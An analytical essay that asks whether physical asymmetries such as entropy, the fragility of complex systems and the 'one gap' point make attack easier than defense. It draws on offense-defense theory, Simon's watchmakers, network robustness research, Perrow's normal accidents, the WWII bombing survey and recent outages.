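# Do physical asymmetries show that offense dominates defense?

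## What it means to say that offense dominates

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. The idea comes from the study of war, where it first described how hard it was to take a neighbor's territory by defeating its army. Writers have since applied it to computer break-ins, terrorism, biological weapons and artificial intelligence. People who say that offense dominates mean, roughly, that attacking is easier than defending.

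Many people who think offense dominates argue that this follows from how the physical world works. They say that disorder is easier to produce than order, that complex societies are fragile, and that an attacker needs only one way in. Each is a claim about a physical asymmetry, a feature of matter, living things or engineered systems that makes harm easier than protection, whoever the actors are. Whether the claims hold up depends a good deal on what "easier" means, which scholars of war have debated since the 1970s.

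### From conquest to a cost ratio

The modern discussion starts with a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its neighbors less safe. According to *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), Jervis described the ease of attack both by how much an attacker's investment achieves against a defender's and by how much a side gains by moving first. He thought that easy attack makes the dilemma worse because it gives states more to fear from each other and more reason to attack first.

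Sean Lynn-Jones, another scholar of international security, put a number on the comparison of investments in 1995. If a state must invest $3 million to defeat a state that has put $1 million into a defensive strategy, he wrote, the balance is 3:1. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann offered a close relative in 1998: the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. The two definitions look interchangeable, but Garfinkel and Dafoe point out a difference. Lynn-Jones's wording implies a fixed exchange rate, so that $6 million must be just enough against $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann tie the ratio to what a particular defender has spent, which leaves room for it to change as the defender spends more. (In Garfinkel and Dafoe's own models it does change, first in the attacker's favor and later in the defender's.)

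The most useful convention is Glaser and Kaufmann's with the reference to territory removed. The attacker-to-defender cost ratio is then what an attacker must spend to succeed, divided by what the defender has spent. A low ratio favors offense. Strictly speaking, offense dominates when the ratio is below 1, meaning that an attacker can succeed while spending less than the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe invert the ratio so that a higher number favors offense, which turns Lynn-Jones's 3:1 into one third. Lynn-Jones (2001) noted in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* that a figure like his is really a "defense-offense balance", since a high number indicates defensive strength.

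Much of the literature uses "offense dominance" more loosely. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, holds that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he calls offense dominant when it is only easier than usual. A fall in the ratio from 3 to 1.5 could count as offense dominance in his sense, although the attacker would still have to spend 50% more than the defender. Evidence that attack is getting cheaper therefore does not show that it is cheaper than defense.

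The ratio also does not determine who wins. Suppose a criminal group needs only $1 for every $10 that a government has spent on protection, a ratio of 0.1. If the government has spent $1 billion and the group can raise $5 million, the group is still $95 million short. Even at a ratio of 3, a small country can still lose to a neighbor with ten times its budget.

### Success as a matter of degree

The definitions by Lynn-Jones and by Glaser and Kaufmann treat an attack as something that either works or fails, and they assume that the two sides' spending determines which. That is a tolerable simplification for some invasions. It fits badly with, say, an attempt to disrupt a country's infrastructure by computer, which may half work, or work one time in five. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore borrow a tool from economics, the contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success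 from what each side invests:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, S is some measure of the attacker's success, and E[S] is the attacker's average expected success. Investment can be measured in dollars, in military capability (analysts of land war sometimes count "Armored Division Equivalents"), or in utility, meaning how much worse off the effort leaves each side. Utility often matters most to a strategist but is very hard to observe, while dollars are easier to count but harder to interpret. Success can be measured by the area an invader captures, the economic value of that area, or simply whether the attack succeeds.

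In a hypothetical case, a defender has spent $1 million, and such a function gives an attacker a 20% chance of success for spending $1 million, a 50% chance for $3 million, and a 90% chance for $8 million. The cost ratio is then 1 for an attacker who will accept a 20% chance, 3 for one who wants a 50% chance, and 8 for one who wants a 90% chance. A cost ratio is therefore incomplete without a stated threshold of success, and it can be much lower for attackers willing to accept long odds.

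We can also use the same figures to fix the budgets and calculate the attacker's chance of success, instead of fixing that chance and calculating the cost. With equal budgets, the attacker's chance here is 20%. Garfinkel and Dafoe define both measures formally. Van Evera had already proposed both for conquest, as the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of victory, or the aggressor's chance of victory against a target with comparable resources.

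The offense-defense balance is hard to measure. Lynn-Jones compares the task to measuring inflation or the fuel economy of cars, where everyone understands the concept but the official figure depends on a somewhat arbitrary test. For land war, he imagines the US Army staging a battle each year at its training center at Fort Irwin, California. The defending commander would get a fixed sum to spend on troops and any existing conventional weapons at current prices. The attacking commander would get more money in each successive battle until the attackers won a set share of the time, perhaps 70% or 90%. The sum they needed would be that year's balance. The absolute number would mean little, but changes from year to year would show the effect of new technology. Lynn-Jones concedes that the test would provide little information about past eras and that the army might not want to lend its best training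 ground for it. Because the balance is so hard to measure directly, the historical evidence is mostly indirect. People count casualties, victories or software flaws and have to infer from them what success would have cost.

### Why a balance needs a goal, a form of conflict and two actors

Garfinkel and Dafoe hold that it is often better to speak of "an" offense-defense balance than of "the" balance, because each balance depends on the objective, the form of conflict and the actors involved. An analysis that leaves out any of these can reach the opposite conclusion about whether offense dominates.

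Whether offense dominates depends most clearly on the attacker's goal. Van Evera writes that thermonuclear weapons gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. He uses "offense" to mean taking and holding territory, and a state that can destroy an invader's cities in return is extremely hard to conquer. If the goal is instead to destroy a city, the same weapons heavily favor the attacker.

The form of conflict matters because costs in one domain are weak evidence of costs in another. Cheap break-ins to computer networks are not evidence that an army can cheaply send tanks across a border. Costs also differ within computer security, for example between copying a company's files and keeping a power grid switched off for a month.

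The balance also depends on who the actors are. Van Evera contrasts the United States, which has ocean frontiers and a vast interior, with Israel, which is small and has much of its industry and population near exposed borders. An invader would need far more of the same weapons to conquer the United States. Garfinkel and Dafoe call a balance between two particular actors, such as England and France, dyadic. A systemic balance describes a typical or idealized pair within a whole system, such as nineteenth-century Europe, so it can be badly wrong for a given pair. They read most accounts of how "the" balance has swung over the centuries as describing European states trying to capture territory.

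Scholars disagree about what the offense-defense balance should include. Lynn-Jones distinguishes four definitions in the literature. The narrowest counts only technology and gives one value for the whole world at a given time. Van Evera's broader definition adds geography, military doctrine, the domestic order of states and even their alliances. Glaser and Kaufmann measure the balance only between two particular states, and a fourth school makes it depend mainly on how skillfully each side uses its forces. Davis, Finel and colleagues challenged Van Evera, as well as Glaser and Kaufmann, in letters published together as *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory*. Lynn-Jones reports one complaint that the broad definition includes so much that "war is more likely when conquest is easy" becomes true by definition.

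People who argue from physical asymmetries are committed to something close to the narrowest definition. They say that attackers have an edge because of entropy, or because complex things are fragile, and those facts are the same for every country and every criminal. If geography, alliances or skill turn out to decide most contests, the asymmetry could be perfectly real and still explain little about who succeeds. (Some critics go further and doubt that any single balance exists.)

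### Four claims that people run together

In everyday use the concept gets looser still. Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), in *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, describes it as a comparison of how easy it is to protect resources with how easy it is to "conquer or destroy" them. Conquest and destruction are different goals, as nuclear weapons show, and a reader who slides from one to the other can take evidence about bombs for evidence about invasions. At least four separate claims travel under the heading of offense dominance:

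- Destroying a thing costs less than making it.
- Attacking a thing costs less than protecting it.
- The worst damage an attacker could do is growing.
- Striking first pays.

The attacker-to-defender cost ratio compares the cost of attacking with the cost of protecting, not the cost of destroying with the cost of making. For example, a bridge costs $10 million to build, and someone who meets no resistance could wreck it for $10,000, a thousandth of that. The owner then spends $50,000 on protection, and an attacker now needs $150,000 to have an even chance of getting through. Wrecking the bridge still costs only 1.5% of what it cost to build, but defense has the advantage because the attacker must outspend the defender three to one. The $10 million is not part of this ratio, but it affects how much the owner stands to lose and therefore how much protection is worth buying.

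The same example can also favor offense. If the owner has a hundred such bridges, protects them equally for a total of $5 million, and cannot move protection between them, an attacker who would be satisfied with wrecking any one of them still needs only $150,000, and the ratio drops to 0.03. Offense now dominates by a wide margin, although each bridge is as hard to wreck as before, because the defender has to protect all of them and the attacker can choose which one to attack. If the attacker instead wants to stop all traffic by wrecking all hundred bridges, the attack costs $15 million and the ratio returns to 3. Much of the disagreement over whether offense dominates may come from people assuming attackers with different goals.

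The claim that the worst possible damage is growing concerns the size of a loss, while the cost ratio concerns the cost of causing one. A laboratory accident or a war could do more harm than ever in a century when most kinds of attack were getting harder to carry out. Growing damage still matters, because a defender who could tolerate one failure in a thousand when failures were small may not be able to when one of them is a catastrophe. That is a reason to demand a higher standard of defense, but it doesn't show whether that standard is cheap or expensive to meet.

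First-strike advantage, the benefit of moving before the other side does, was half of Jervis's original account. Glaser and Kaufmann argued for treating it as a separate concept, and Garfinkel and Dafoe agree. Van Evera shows how it is connected to the ease of conquest. Suppose one state has twice the forces of another, and a surprise attack by the weaker state would reverse the ratio. If conquest takes a three-to-one advantage, neither state could conquer the other before or after the strike, so the surprise gains little. If conquest takes only a 1.5-to-one advantage, the weaker state could have been conquered before the strike but can conquer the other state after it. Easier conquest therefore increases the benefit of striking first. That benefit can also exist when conquest is impossible, since a country that leaves its bombers in the open gives even a rival that could never occupy it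 a reason to strike first.

### Three arguments and what would test them

The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould's 1998 essay *The Great Asymmetry* contrasts slow building with quick destruction. Others ground this contrast in entropy, a measure of how many detailed arrangements of parts look the same from outside. The parts of a machine or a body can be arranged in vastly more broken ways than working ones. According to the fragility argument, complex societies suffer damage out of proportion to the shocks, so one attacker among billions of people could be enough. The one-gap argument is that attackers need to find one vulnerability while defenders need to find them all, as stated in *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, a page by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development.

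The argument from breaking and building needs evidence that attackers do better against protected targets as destruction gets easier. More examples of easy destruction would not help, because the bridge example already shows that defenders can have the advantage even when destruction is easy. War offers a test, since weapons have become far deadlier over time. If the argument is right, attackers should now need fewer resources to succeed, relative to what defenders need to stop them. If deadlier weapons have helped defenders just as much, we cannot infer that attacking is easy from the fact that breaking things is easy.

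Testing the fragility argument requires measuring how damage grows with the size of the shock. A shock twice as large that does ten times the harm would support the argument, particularly if complex societies fare worse than simple ones. Quick recovery from large shocks would count against it. Testing the part about a lone attacker also requires figures on how many people have both the wish and the ability to do mass harm.

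If the one-gap argument is right, attackers will keep finding openings at about the same rate however hard defenders look. The argument would be weaker if long searches turned up fewer and fewer flaws, or if attackers and defenders tended to find the same ones, because each repair would then leave attackers with fewer openings. PauseAI adds that deploying a repair takes longer than attacking. If that is generally true, a defender could find every flaw and still lose to an attacker who exploits one before the repair is deployed.

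## The argument that breaking is easier than building

The argument starts from the everyday observation that things take much longer to make than to wreck. Gould based his version on a remark about the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, whom the French revolutionary authorities guillotined in 1794. Lavoisier's friend, the mathematician Joseph Louis Lagrange, said that cutting off the head had taken a moment and that France might not see its equal for a hundred years. Gould thought that much the same is true of nearly any complex system, because such systems can only be built step by step, with each step depending on earlier ones, while destroying them can take a tiny fraction of that time. In his examples, one day of fire wiped out a thousand years of learning at the library of Alexandria, fire consumed a London that had taken centuries to build, and a single blow or shot killed the last moa, a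 giant flightless bird of New Zealand that had taken millions of years to evolve.

Gould also thought technology makes the asymmetry more dangerous. He suspected that 20 Hitlers ruled over small groups of Europeans a thousand years ago, but having only bows and battering rams limited the harm they could do. By 1998, he wrote, one evil man could engineer the murder of millions in months. He guessed that average morality had nonetheless improved a great deal. He was trying to explain why so many people associate science with destruction.

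In a footnote to *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, argues that explosions are harder to stop than to set off by surprise. On this view, physics favors offense because it is far easier to release a great deal of energy at a chosen place than to build something that can survive it.

### Counting the ways to be broken

The usual explanation for this is the second law of thermodynamics, which holds that the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. Erasmatazz's *The Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2025) begins by illustrating the law with four coins. Four coins can land in 16 ways. Only one of these is all heads, while six have two heads and two tails, so an even split is six times as likely as all heads. With 100 coins, there are about 10^29 ways to get an even split and still only one way to get all heads. An even split is more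 likely only because there are more ways to get one, and nothing pushes the coins toward it.

The physicist's formula for entropy turns this count into a quantity:

S = k ln W

Here W is the number of detailed arrangements that look the same from outside, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The logarithm makes the entropies of two separate systems add, since their numbers of arrangements multiply.

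A machine with 20 parts, each of which can sit in any of 10 positions, has 10^20 possible arrangements. If only one of them works, the entropy of "working" is k ln 1, which is zero, and the entropy of "broken" is about 46k. Moving any part of the working machine breaks it. If one part is already out of place, moving a random part to a random new position repairs the machine only one time in 180, because the move has to involve the right part out of 20 and put it in the right one of nine other positions. Real machines tolerate some variation and so have more than one working arrangement, but even if 10^15 arrangements worked, a random shuffle would still give a broken machine 99,999 times out of 100,000.

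A random change to a complex, working thing almost always does harm. This is the best physical support for the argument that breaking is easier than building, and it holds for a machine, a cell or a power station, whoever the attacker is.

Builders don't work at random, so the toy example does not show that building is 10^20 times as hard as breaking. A mechanic with a plan can assemble the machine in 20 moves, and breaking it takes one. If someone moves one part, the mechanic can find it in at most 20 checks and put it back in one move.

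Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, explained why the huge counts mislead. He described a safe with 10 dials and 100 settings on each, which also gives 10^20 combinations. Someone trying them blindly would need about 5 × 10^19 attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the correct setting, the average falls to about 500, because the person can find the settings one at a time. A builder who can recognize and keep partial results has the same advantage.

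Simon's better-known example has two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who build watches of 1,000 parts and keep having to answer the telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora assembles the parts into stable groups of ten, then joins those groups in tens, and so loses only the group in hand. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption with each part, Tempus gets through a whole watch about once in 23,000 attempts, while Hora finishes a group nine times in ten. In a passage that Hapgood's *Simon's Watchmakers and the Future of Courseware* (2016) quotes, Simon puts Tempus's time per watch at about 4,000 times Hora's. (Counting every part that each of them has to add gives a figure closer to 2,000, which is still enormous.)

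Both watchmakers build in sequence, as Gould says everyone must. How much work a disturbance destroys depends on whether the intermediate stages are stable. A hammer would wreck either man's finished watch, but Hora could rebuild from whatever groups of parts survived.

### What it takes to demolish a house

Buildings offer a rough check on the size of the asymmetry in practice. In *Life Cycle Energy Analysis of Eight Residential Houses in Brisbane, Australia*, Guan, Walmsely and Chen (2015) estimated the energy each house would use over 50 years, from making the materials to carting away the rubble. Making the materials and building the house accounted for 10% to 30% of the total, living in it for 65% to 90%, and demolition generally for less than 4%.

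Their figures per square meter allow a more direct comparison. Demolishing a brick or concrete house takes about 176 megajoules per square meter of floor. Production takes 645 megajoules per square meter for a concrete ground slab, 251 for a tiled roof with a timber frame, and 860 for a double brick wall. For a house with about as much wall area as floor area, producing all three takes roughly ten times the energy of demolition.

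That factor of ten is very approximate. The demolition figures come from a calculator for buildings of 465 to 1,395 square meters, and only one of the eight houses was that big. Guan and colleagues also warn that estimates of the energy embodied in a building can differ by up to a factor of ten depending on the method. And they studied orderly demolition, which includes the energy used to haul debris to a landfill, a step a vandal would skip. Still, the figures support Gould's claim that building takes more than destroying, though the factor is far smaller than the astronomical ones the counting argument suggests.

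Entropy has very little to do with even that factor of ten. The minimum energy the second law requires to put the toy machine's 20 parts in order is the entropy difference, 46k, multiplied by the temperature. At room temperature that is about 2 × 10^-19 joules, less than the energy of a single photon of red light. The second law requires almost no energy to put large objects in the right places. Houses take a lot of energy to build because kilns have to fire bricks and cement.

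### Order on a sunlit planet

The second law also allows order to increase in some places, because it forbids a fall in entropy only in an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings. A freezer turns water into orderly ice by releasing heat into the kitchen. The Earth receives sunlight and sends nearly the same amount of energy back into space as infrared radiation, which carries away far more entropy than the sunlight brought in, so plants, animals and builders can keep creating order for as long as the Sun shines.

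A few writers have applied the second law of thermodynamics literally to human societies. *Formation of Global Tendencies* (Shapovalov and Kazakov, 2008) proposes that natural disasters, wars and industrial accidents all increase entropy and that a tendency toward destruction now prevails. But under its hypothesis, order in an open system grows when it is below a critical level and decays when it is above it, and that level depends on how open the system is. Testing this would require measuring both a civilization's order and its critical level, and it is hard to see how anyone would do either. The hypothesis is speculative, and even if it were right, it would describe a general drift toward disorder rather than an advantage for one side in a fight.

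Attackers need order too. A missile is a rare arrangement of parts, and the toy count applies to it as much as to the building it targets. Moving one of its parts at random will probably make it fail. The missile also depends on mines, factories, fuel and trained people, all of which have to be in the right places. Weapons rust, and crews forget their training. The second law therefore creates difficulties for both attackers and defenders, and it doesn't determine whose are greater.

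This reply has limits, because an attacker can use ordered objects that other people have already made. A match is an ordered object too, but it costs only a few cents because a factory makes millions of them. Nick Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment takes this to the extreme by imagining that ordinary people could make nuclear weapons at very little cost. Real weapons range from trivially cheap to enormously expensive, and we can't use entropy to work out where a given weapon falls in that range.

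### The missing defender

In August 2022 engineers demolished two unfinished towers near Delhi, of 32 and 29 floors. Joseph and Boominathan, in *Engineering challenges behind demolition highrise structure delayed detonation techniques Delhi India*, describe a site surrounded by apartment blocks, with a gas pipeline underground. The engineers had to avoid harming the neighbors, but they had no defender to get past, because the Supreme Court had ruled that the towers should come down.

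Comparisons between building and breaking nearly always leave out the defender in this way, and the bridge example showed how much that can matter. For an attacker who keeps trying, the average cost of a successful attack is

C = (m + d) / p

Here m is the cost of the means of destruction, d is the cost of getting it to the target, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Dividing C by what the defender has spent gives a form of the attacker-to-defender cost ratio.

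Suppose a weapon costs $1,000, getting it to the target costs $4,000, and one attempt in 20 succeeds. Each success then costs the attacker $100,000 on average. If the defender has spent $50,000, the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's is 2, and defense has the advantage. If the weapon became free, the average cost of a success would fall by only a fifth, to $80,000, and the ratio would fall to 1.6. A deadlier weapon that doubled the chance of success at the original price would help the attacker more, bringing the ratio down to 1. Destructive power can therefore matter a great deal, through its effect on the cost of the whole attempt and its chance of success.

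Defenders can change several terms in the same formula. Distance makes delivery harder. It also weakens an explosion, because when energy spreads out evenly in all directions, a wall ten times as far away receives about a hundredth as much on each square meter. Shielding lowers the chance of success, and so does detection, which can stop an attempt before any energy is released. Herd compares stopping explosions with setting them off "by surprise", but good detection removes the surprise. Stopping an explosion already in progress is hopeless, but guards, border inspectors and police mostly try to act earlier. A reader commenting on Herd's post objected more broadly that biotechnology comes closest to favoring attackers so strongly, and that other fields may not resemble it.

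Easy destruction can even work against an attacker who wants to take something. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) models an invasion as an auction in which both sides spend resources to raise their scores, and the side with the higher score wins the territory. Neither side gets its resources back. A stronger attack does more damage to the territory, so victory is worth less to the invader. As a result, the defender is more than twice as likely to win as the invader, even when attacking takes no more resources than defending.

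The result comes from a model, and real invaders may not weigh their losses and gains so carefully. It also gives no reassurance about attackers who want destruction for its own sake. But it does show that the fragility of valuable things can help either the attacker or the defender. Hardly any burglars, for example, would gain from burning down the house they want to get into.

### Repair and copying

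Gould compares how long a thing takes to build with how long it takes to destroy. For things that people can rebuild, a more useful comparison is between how often destruction happens and how fast repair follows. If a fraction b of standing houses burns down each year, and builders replace a fraction r of the missing ones each year, the share standing in the long run is

r / (r + b)

If 1% of houses burn down each year and half of the missing ones are rebuilt each year, about 98% will be standing at any time. This is true whether a house burns down in ten minutes or ten hours. Gould believed that people perform 10,000 small acts of kindness for each rare moment of cruelty. He called the cruelty "sadly balancing", but if destructive acts are rare enough, builders can stay ahead even though building takes longer than destroying.

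A model economy gives some further support to the idea that an advantage for destruction at the level of single items need not carry over to the system they belong to. *Schumpeterian economic dynamics as a quantifiable minimum model of evolution* (2009) describes an economy in which goods help to produce or destroy one another, and the majority of these influences ordinarily decides what happens to each good. The patterns in the economy's behavior persisted under a harsher rule, in which a single active destructive influence outweighs any number of productive ones. The destruction in this model comes from competing products, so the result is weak evidence about sabotage.

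Copying helps more than repair when the valuable thing is information. If a manuscript has an even chance of perishing in a given century, ten copies in ten cities, each with the same independent chance, will all perish only about once in 1,024 cases. Ten copies on the same shelf are less safe because one fire can burn them all. Making a tenth copy also takes much less work than writing the text did. Copying reverses Gould's asymmetry, since the defender can easily multiply the text and the attacker has to find every copy. But attackers can also copy things, including designs for weapons.

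Lavoisier had published his chemistry, so other chemists could go on using it after he was guillotined. But his death prevented whatever he would have discovered next.

### What nobody can repair

The argument that breaking is easier than building is strongest when the loss is irreversible. Londoners rebuilt their city after the Great Fire, but nobody could bring back Lavoisier after his execution or New Zealand's moas after hunters wiped them out. Gould's comparison of one blow with millions of years slightly understates the effort of destruction, since hunters had to kill all the other moas before anyone could kill the last one. A text is also lost for good once every copy has burned, as are the people killed when a building collapses, however quickly builders replace it.

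If damage is permanent, r in the repair formula is zero, and the share still standing falls toward zero at any rate of destruction above zero. At 1% a year, half of an irreplaceable stock is gone after 69 years. At 0.1% a year, losing half takes almost 700 years.

Permanent damage also makes it less reassuring that attackers' advantages tend not to last, because a defense that arrives ten years later can't help a group that has already been destroyed. As *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* points out, a temporary advantage can have permanent consequences for the group it destroys.

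Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for anyone who doubts the argument. A bunker deep under rock may survive a near miss, but nobody can put a whole city in one, and no ordinary building survives a nuclear explosion close by. Shielding therefore gives a city almost no protection, and repair can't bring back the dead. Defenders can still try to prevent the explosion by keeping the materials out of reach, threatening to retaliate, or intercepting the weapon. On interception, however, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defense program of the 1980s, could not produce an impermeable shield despite heavy investment.

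The argument supports a narrower conclusion than that offense dominates defense. Wrecking an undefended target usually takes less time and energy than making it did. When a loss is permanent, the defender must stop nearly every serious attempt. Consider a target that will face 100 independent attempts over a century. If it can be rebuilt each time, a defense that stops 90% of them leaves its owner to rebuild it about ten times. If it can't be rebuilt, the same defense gives it about one chance in 38,000 of surviving the century, and a 90% chance of survival requires stopping about 99.9% of the attempts. Physics doesn't determine what resources a defense would need to meet that higher standard.

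## The argument that complex societies are fragile and one attacker is enough

According to the fragility argument, the parts of a modern society depend on each other, so a small failure can spread and do far more harm than the initial damage, whereas wrecking a house mainly harms the people who live in it. People who make this argument usually add that as technology gives more people the means to cause destruction, someone will almost certainly use them. The argument depends on both claims. If damage stayed local, one attacker could do little to a whole society, and if hardly anyone had both the means and the wish to do harm, fragility would mostly matter for accidents.

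### How small failures spread

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known account of spreading failures after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He wrote in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) that some local failures are inevitable in a complex system, and that tight internal connections occasionally let even a small one bring down the whole system. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines the two properties Perrow had in mind. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't immediately understand. It has tight coupling if a change in one part quickly changes many others. Perrow called the resulting disasters "normal accidents", meaning that the system's design makes them inevitable, though they may be rare.

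A simple model shows how much coupling can matter. If each failure causes R further failures on average, and R is below 1, a single initial failure leads to an average total of

1 / (1 - R)

That is two failures if R is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9, and a hundred if it is 0.99. At 1 or above, the cascade may continue until no parts are left to fail. Modest decoupling can therefore help a great deal, since lowering R from 0.99 to 0.9 prevents nine tenths of the failures.

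Perrow's remedy is to build systems in modules, so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the next. The watchmaker Hora, for the same reason, lost only the group of parts in his hand. Perrow found a social example in the American textile industry of the 19th century. The huge integrated mills of New England were very efficient but vulnerable to downturns, fires and floods. The industry around Philadelphia was just as large but consisted of small firms, and when one failed, its workers moved to another nearby.

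Perrow thought that existing nuclear plants could not be made modular and that society should abandon them. Dulac and colleagues consider him too pessimistic. They agree that backup devices can make things worse by adding complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed in a Michigan reactor as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers have other options. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft well apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. A ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody has predicted every way it might sink. On this view, designers often accept tight coupling for the sake of efficiency, and they could choose differently.

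Perrow's own later judgments also weaken the case that such disasters are inevitable. He doesn't count Chernobyl or Fukushima as normal accidents, because he blames both on management failures that complexity and coupling only made worse.

It is also unclear how much an attacker could gain from the kind of failure Perrow describes. A normal accident comes from interactions that the system's designers didn't foresee, and most attackers know less about the system than its designers do. They might set off a cascade by luck, but they couldn't count on it. Perrow's point about concentration is more worrying because it doesn't depend on surprising interactions. He argues that larger stores of hazardous substances and larger populations in risky places magnify the consequences of terrorist attacks, as well as those of accidents and natural disasters.

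### Networks with hubs

Attackers wouldn't need luck if a network depended on a few parts that they could recognize. Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), compared two model networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, so that the average node had four links. In one of them the links joined pairs of nodes at random, and most nodes had close to four. The other was "scale-free", meaning that the share of nodes with k links followed a power law:

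P(k) ∝ k^-3

Under this law, nodes with twice as many links are an eighth as common. This decline is slow enough that a few dozen of the 10,000 nodes have 40 links or more, whereas a node with that many would practically never occur in the random network.

When Albert and colleagues removed 5% of the scale-free network's nodes at random, the average shortest path between the remaining nodes stayed the same, because a random choice nearly always hit a node with few links. When they removed the 5% with the most links, the average path doubled. In the random network, the choice of nodes made little difference. The scale-free network fell apart after they removed about 18% of its nodes, starting with the most connected, compared with 28% for the random network.

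They also tested a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes. Each node was an autonomous system, a separately run network such as an internet provider's. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random had no effect on the average path length, but removing the most connected 2.5% more than tripled it. Removing about the most connected 3% broke the map into disconnected pieces.

The result shows a real difference between accidents and attacks, but it doesn't show that one attacker is enough. Even 3% of the internet map is about 190 separately run networks. The simulations also leave out repair and how hard it would be for an attacker to remove a node. Owners have good reason to protect their best-connected nodes most heavily.

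Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, objected that engineers don't build the internet around central hubs. A router, the device that directs traffic, can handle only so much data per second, so a router with many links has to run them slowly. Engineers therefore use routers with a few fast links in the core and routers with many slower links near the edge. Losing an edge router cuts off the users it serves but has little effect on anyone else. Doyle and colleagues also compared toy networks whose nodes had exactly the same numbers of links but were connected differently. The network that followed engineering practice could carry nearly 120 times as much traffic as the one with central hubs, and even after substantial damage it outperformed the intact hub network.

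Doyle and colleagues' evidence concerns routers, while Albert and colleagues had mapped autonomous systems, so it doesn't directly refute the earlier result. But it does show that counting the links at each node isn't enough to tell how fragile a network is. Doyle and colleagues think the internet's real weakness is parts that keep working but do the wrong thing, as when a virus spreads through the same mechanisms that make the network so adaptable. The internet copes very well with parts that stop working, because traffic takes another route.

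Scale-free networks may also be uncommon. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) fitted power laws to 928 networks from biology, technology, transport and social life. Only 4% showed the strongest evidence of being scale-free, and 49% showed none. In 88% of cases, a log-normal distribution, which can also produce some very well-connected nodes, fitted at least as well as a power law. Among technological networks, 28% showed strong evidence and only 8% showed none, whereas all three airport networks and 46 of the 49 road networks showed none. Fungal networks made up an unusually large share of the collection (28%), but leaving them out raises the proportion with the strongest evidence only from 4% to 5%.

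*True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) disputes this, concluding that many real networks are scale-free after allowing for their limited size. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, traces the disagreement partly to definitions, since some researchers use "scale-free" to describe the pattern a network would approach if it kept growing forever and others use it to describe the pattern in the data they have. Holme thinks that having a heavy tail, where a few nodes have vastly more links than the rest, matters far more than fitting a power law exactly.

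That seems right for fragility. A log-normal network can have hubs too, so Broido and Clauset's figures don't show that real networks are safe from targeted attacks. But the figures make it hard to treat fragile hubs as a general property of complex systems. Among routers, the nodes with the most links turned out not to be the critical ones.

### Damage and recovery

A society's losses depend on both how far damage spreads and how fast people repair it. The Allied bombing of Germany is an unusually well-documented test of this. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), Allied aircraft dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs in Europe. In Germany, they destroyed or heavily damaged about 20% of all homes and killed some 300,000 civilians. Yet German arms production tripled after Albert Speer became armaments minister in early 1942.

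The survey concedes that the rise in output isn't conclusive by itself. Output might have grown even faster without the raids. The detailed studies of ten bombed cities are better evidence. Before the autumn of 1944, production in these cities typically fell moderately after a raid and largely recovered within a few weeks. German industry had plenty of spare machinery, much of it ran only one shift a day, and managers could move large numbers of workers to repairs. Most factories also stood on the edges of the cities, where they suffered relatively little damage.

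The bombing of the ball-bearing industry came closest to an attack on a hub, since about half the industry's output came from a single area. A raid in August 1943 cut production there to 35% of its earlier level by September. But the Americans lost 36 of 200 bombers in that raid and 62 of 228 in a second one in October. They then suspended deep raids without fighter escorts. The survey found no measurable effect on essential war production.

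Germany's ability to recover had limits. The British dropped 46,000 tons of bombs in 1941 and 676,000 tons in 1944. From the autumn of 1944 the raids knocked out the steel industry and substantially impaired the supply of electricity. We would expect this if losses grow disproportionately once damage outpaces repair, but Germany had so many other problems by then that the survey couldn't isolate the effect of the raids. Doing that much damage also took an enormous effort. The Allied air forces had up to 1.3 million people in combat commands and lost almost 160,000 men.

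The survey attributes much of this resilience to slack, because Germany had not fully mobilized its economy. A modern economy with small stocks and little spare capacity might do worse. Two recent accidents give some idea of how such an economy copes with disruption.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. A single mistake caused all this damage, and, as in the Michigan reactor, it came from a safety measure. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. But those companies take in roughly $50 billion a day, so they lost about a tenth of a day's revenue. CrowdStrike reported that about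 97% of its Windows sensors, the programs that protect customers' machines, were back online within a week.

On April 28, 2025, a cascade of generator shutdowns cut off power to nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal within seconds. Operators had restored almost all of it by the next morning. The Spanish employers' association CEOE estimated the cost to Spain at €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of annual output, which is a little over a third of one day's output. Several people died. The grid was fragile in Perrow's sense, because the failure spread faster than anyone could react. But the economic loss was roughly proportional to the time people spent without power.

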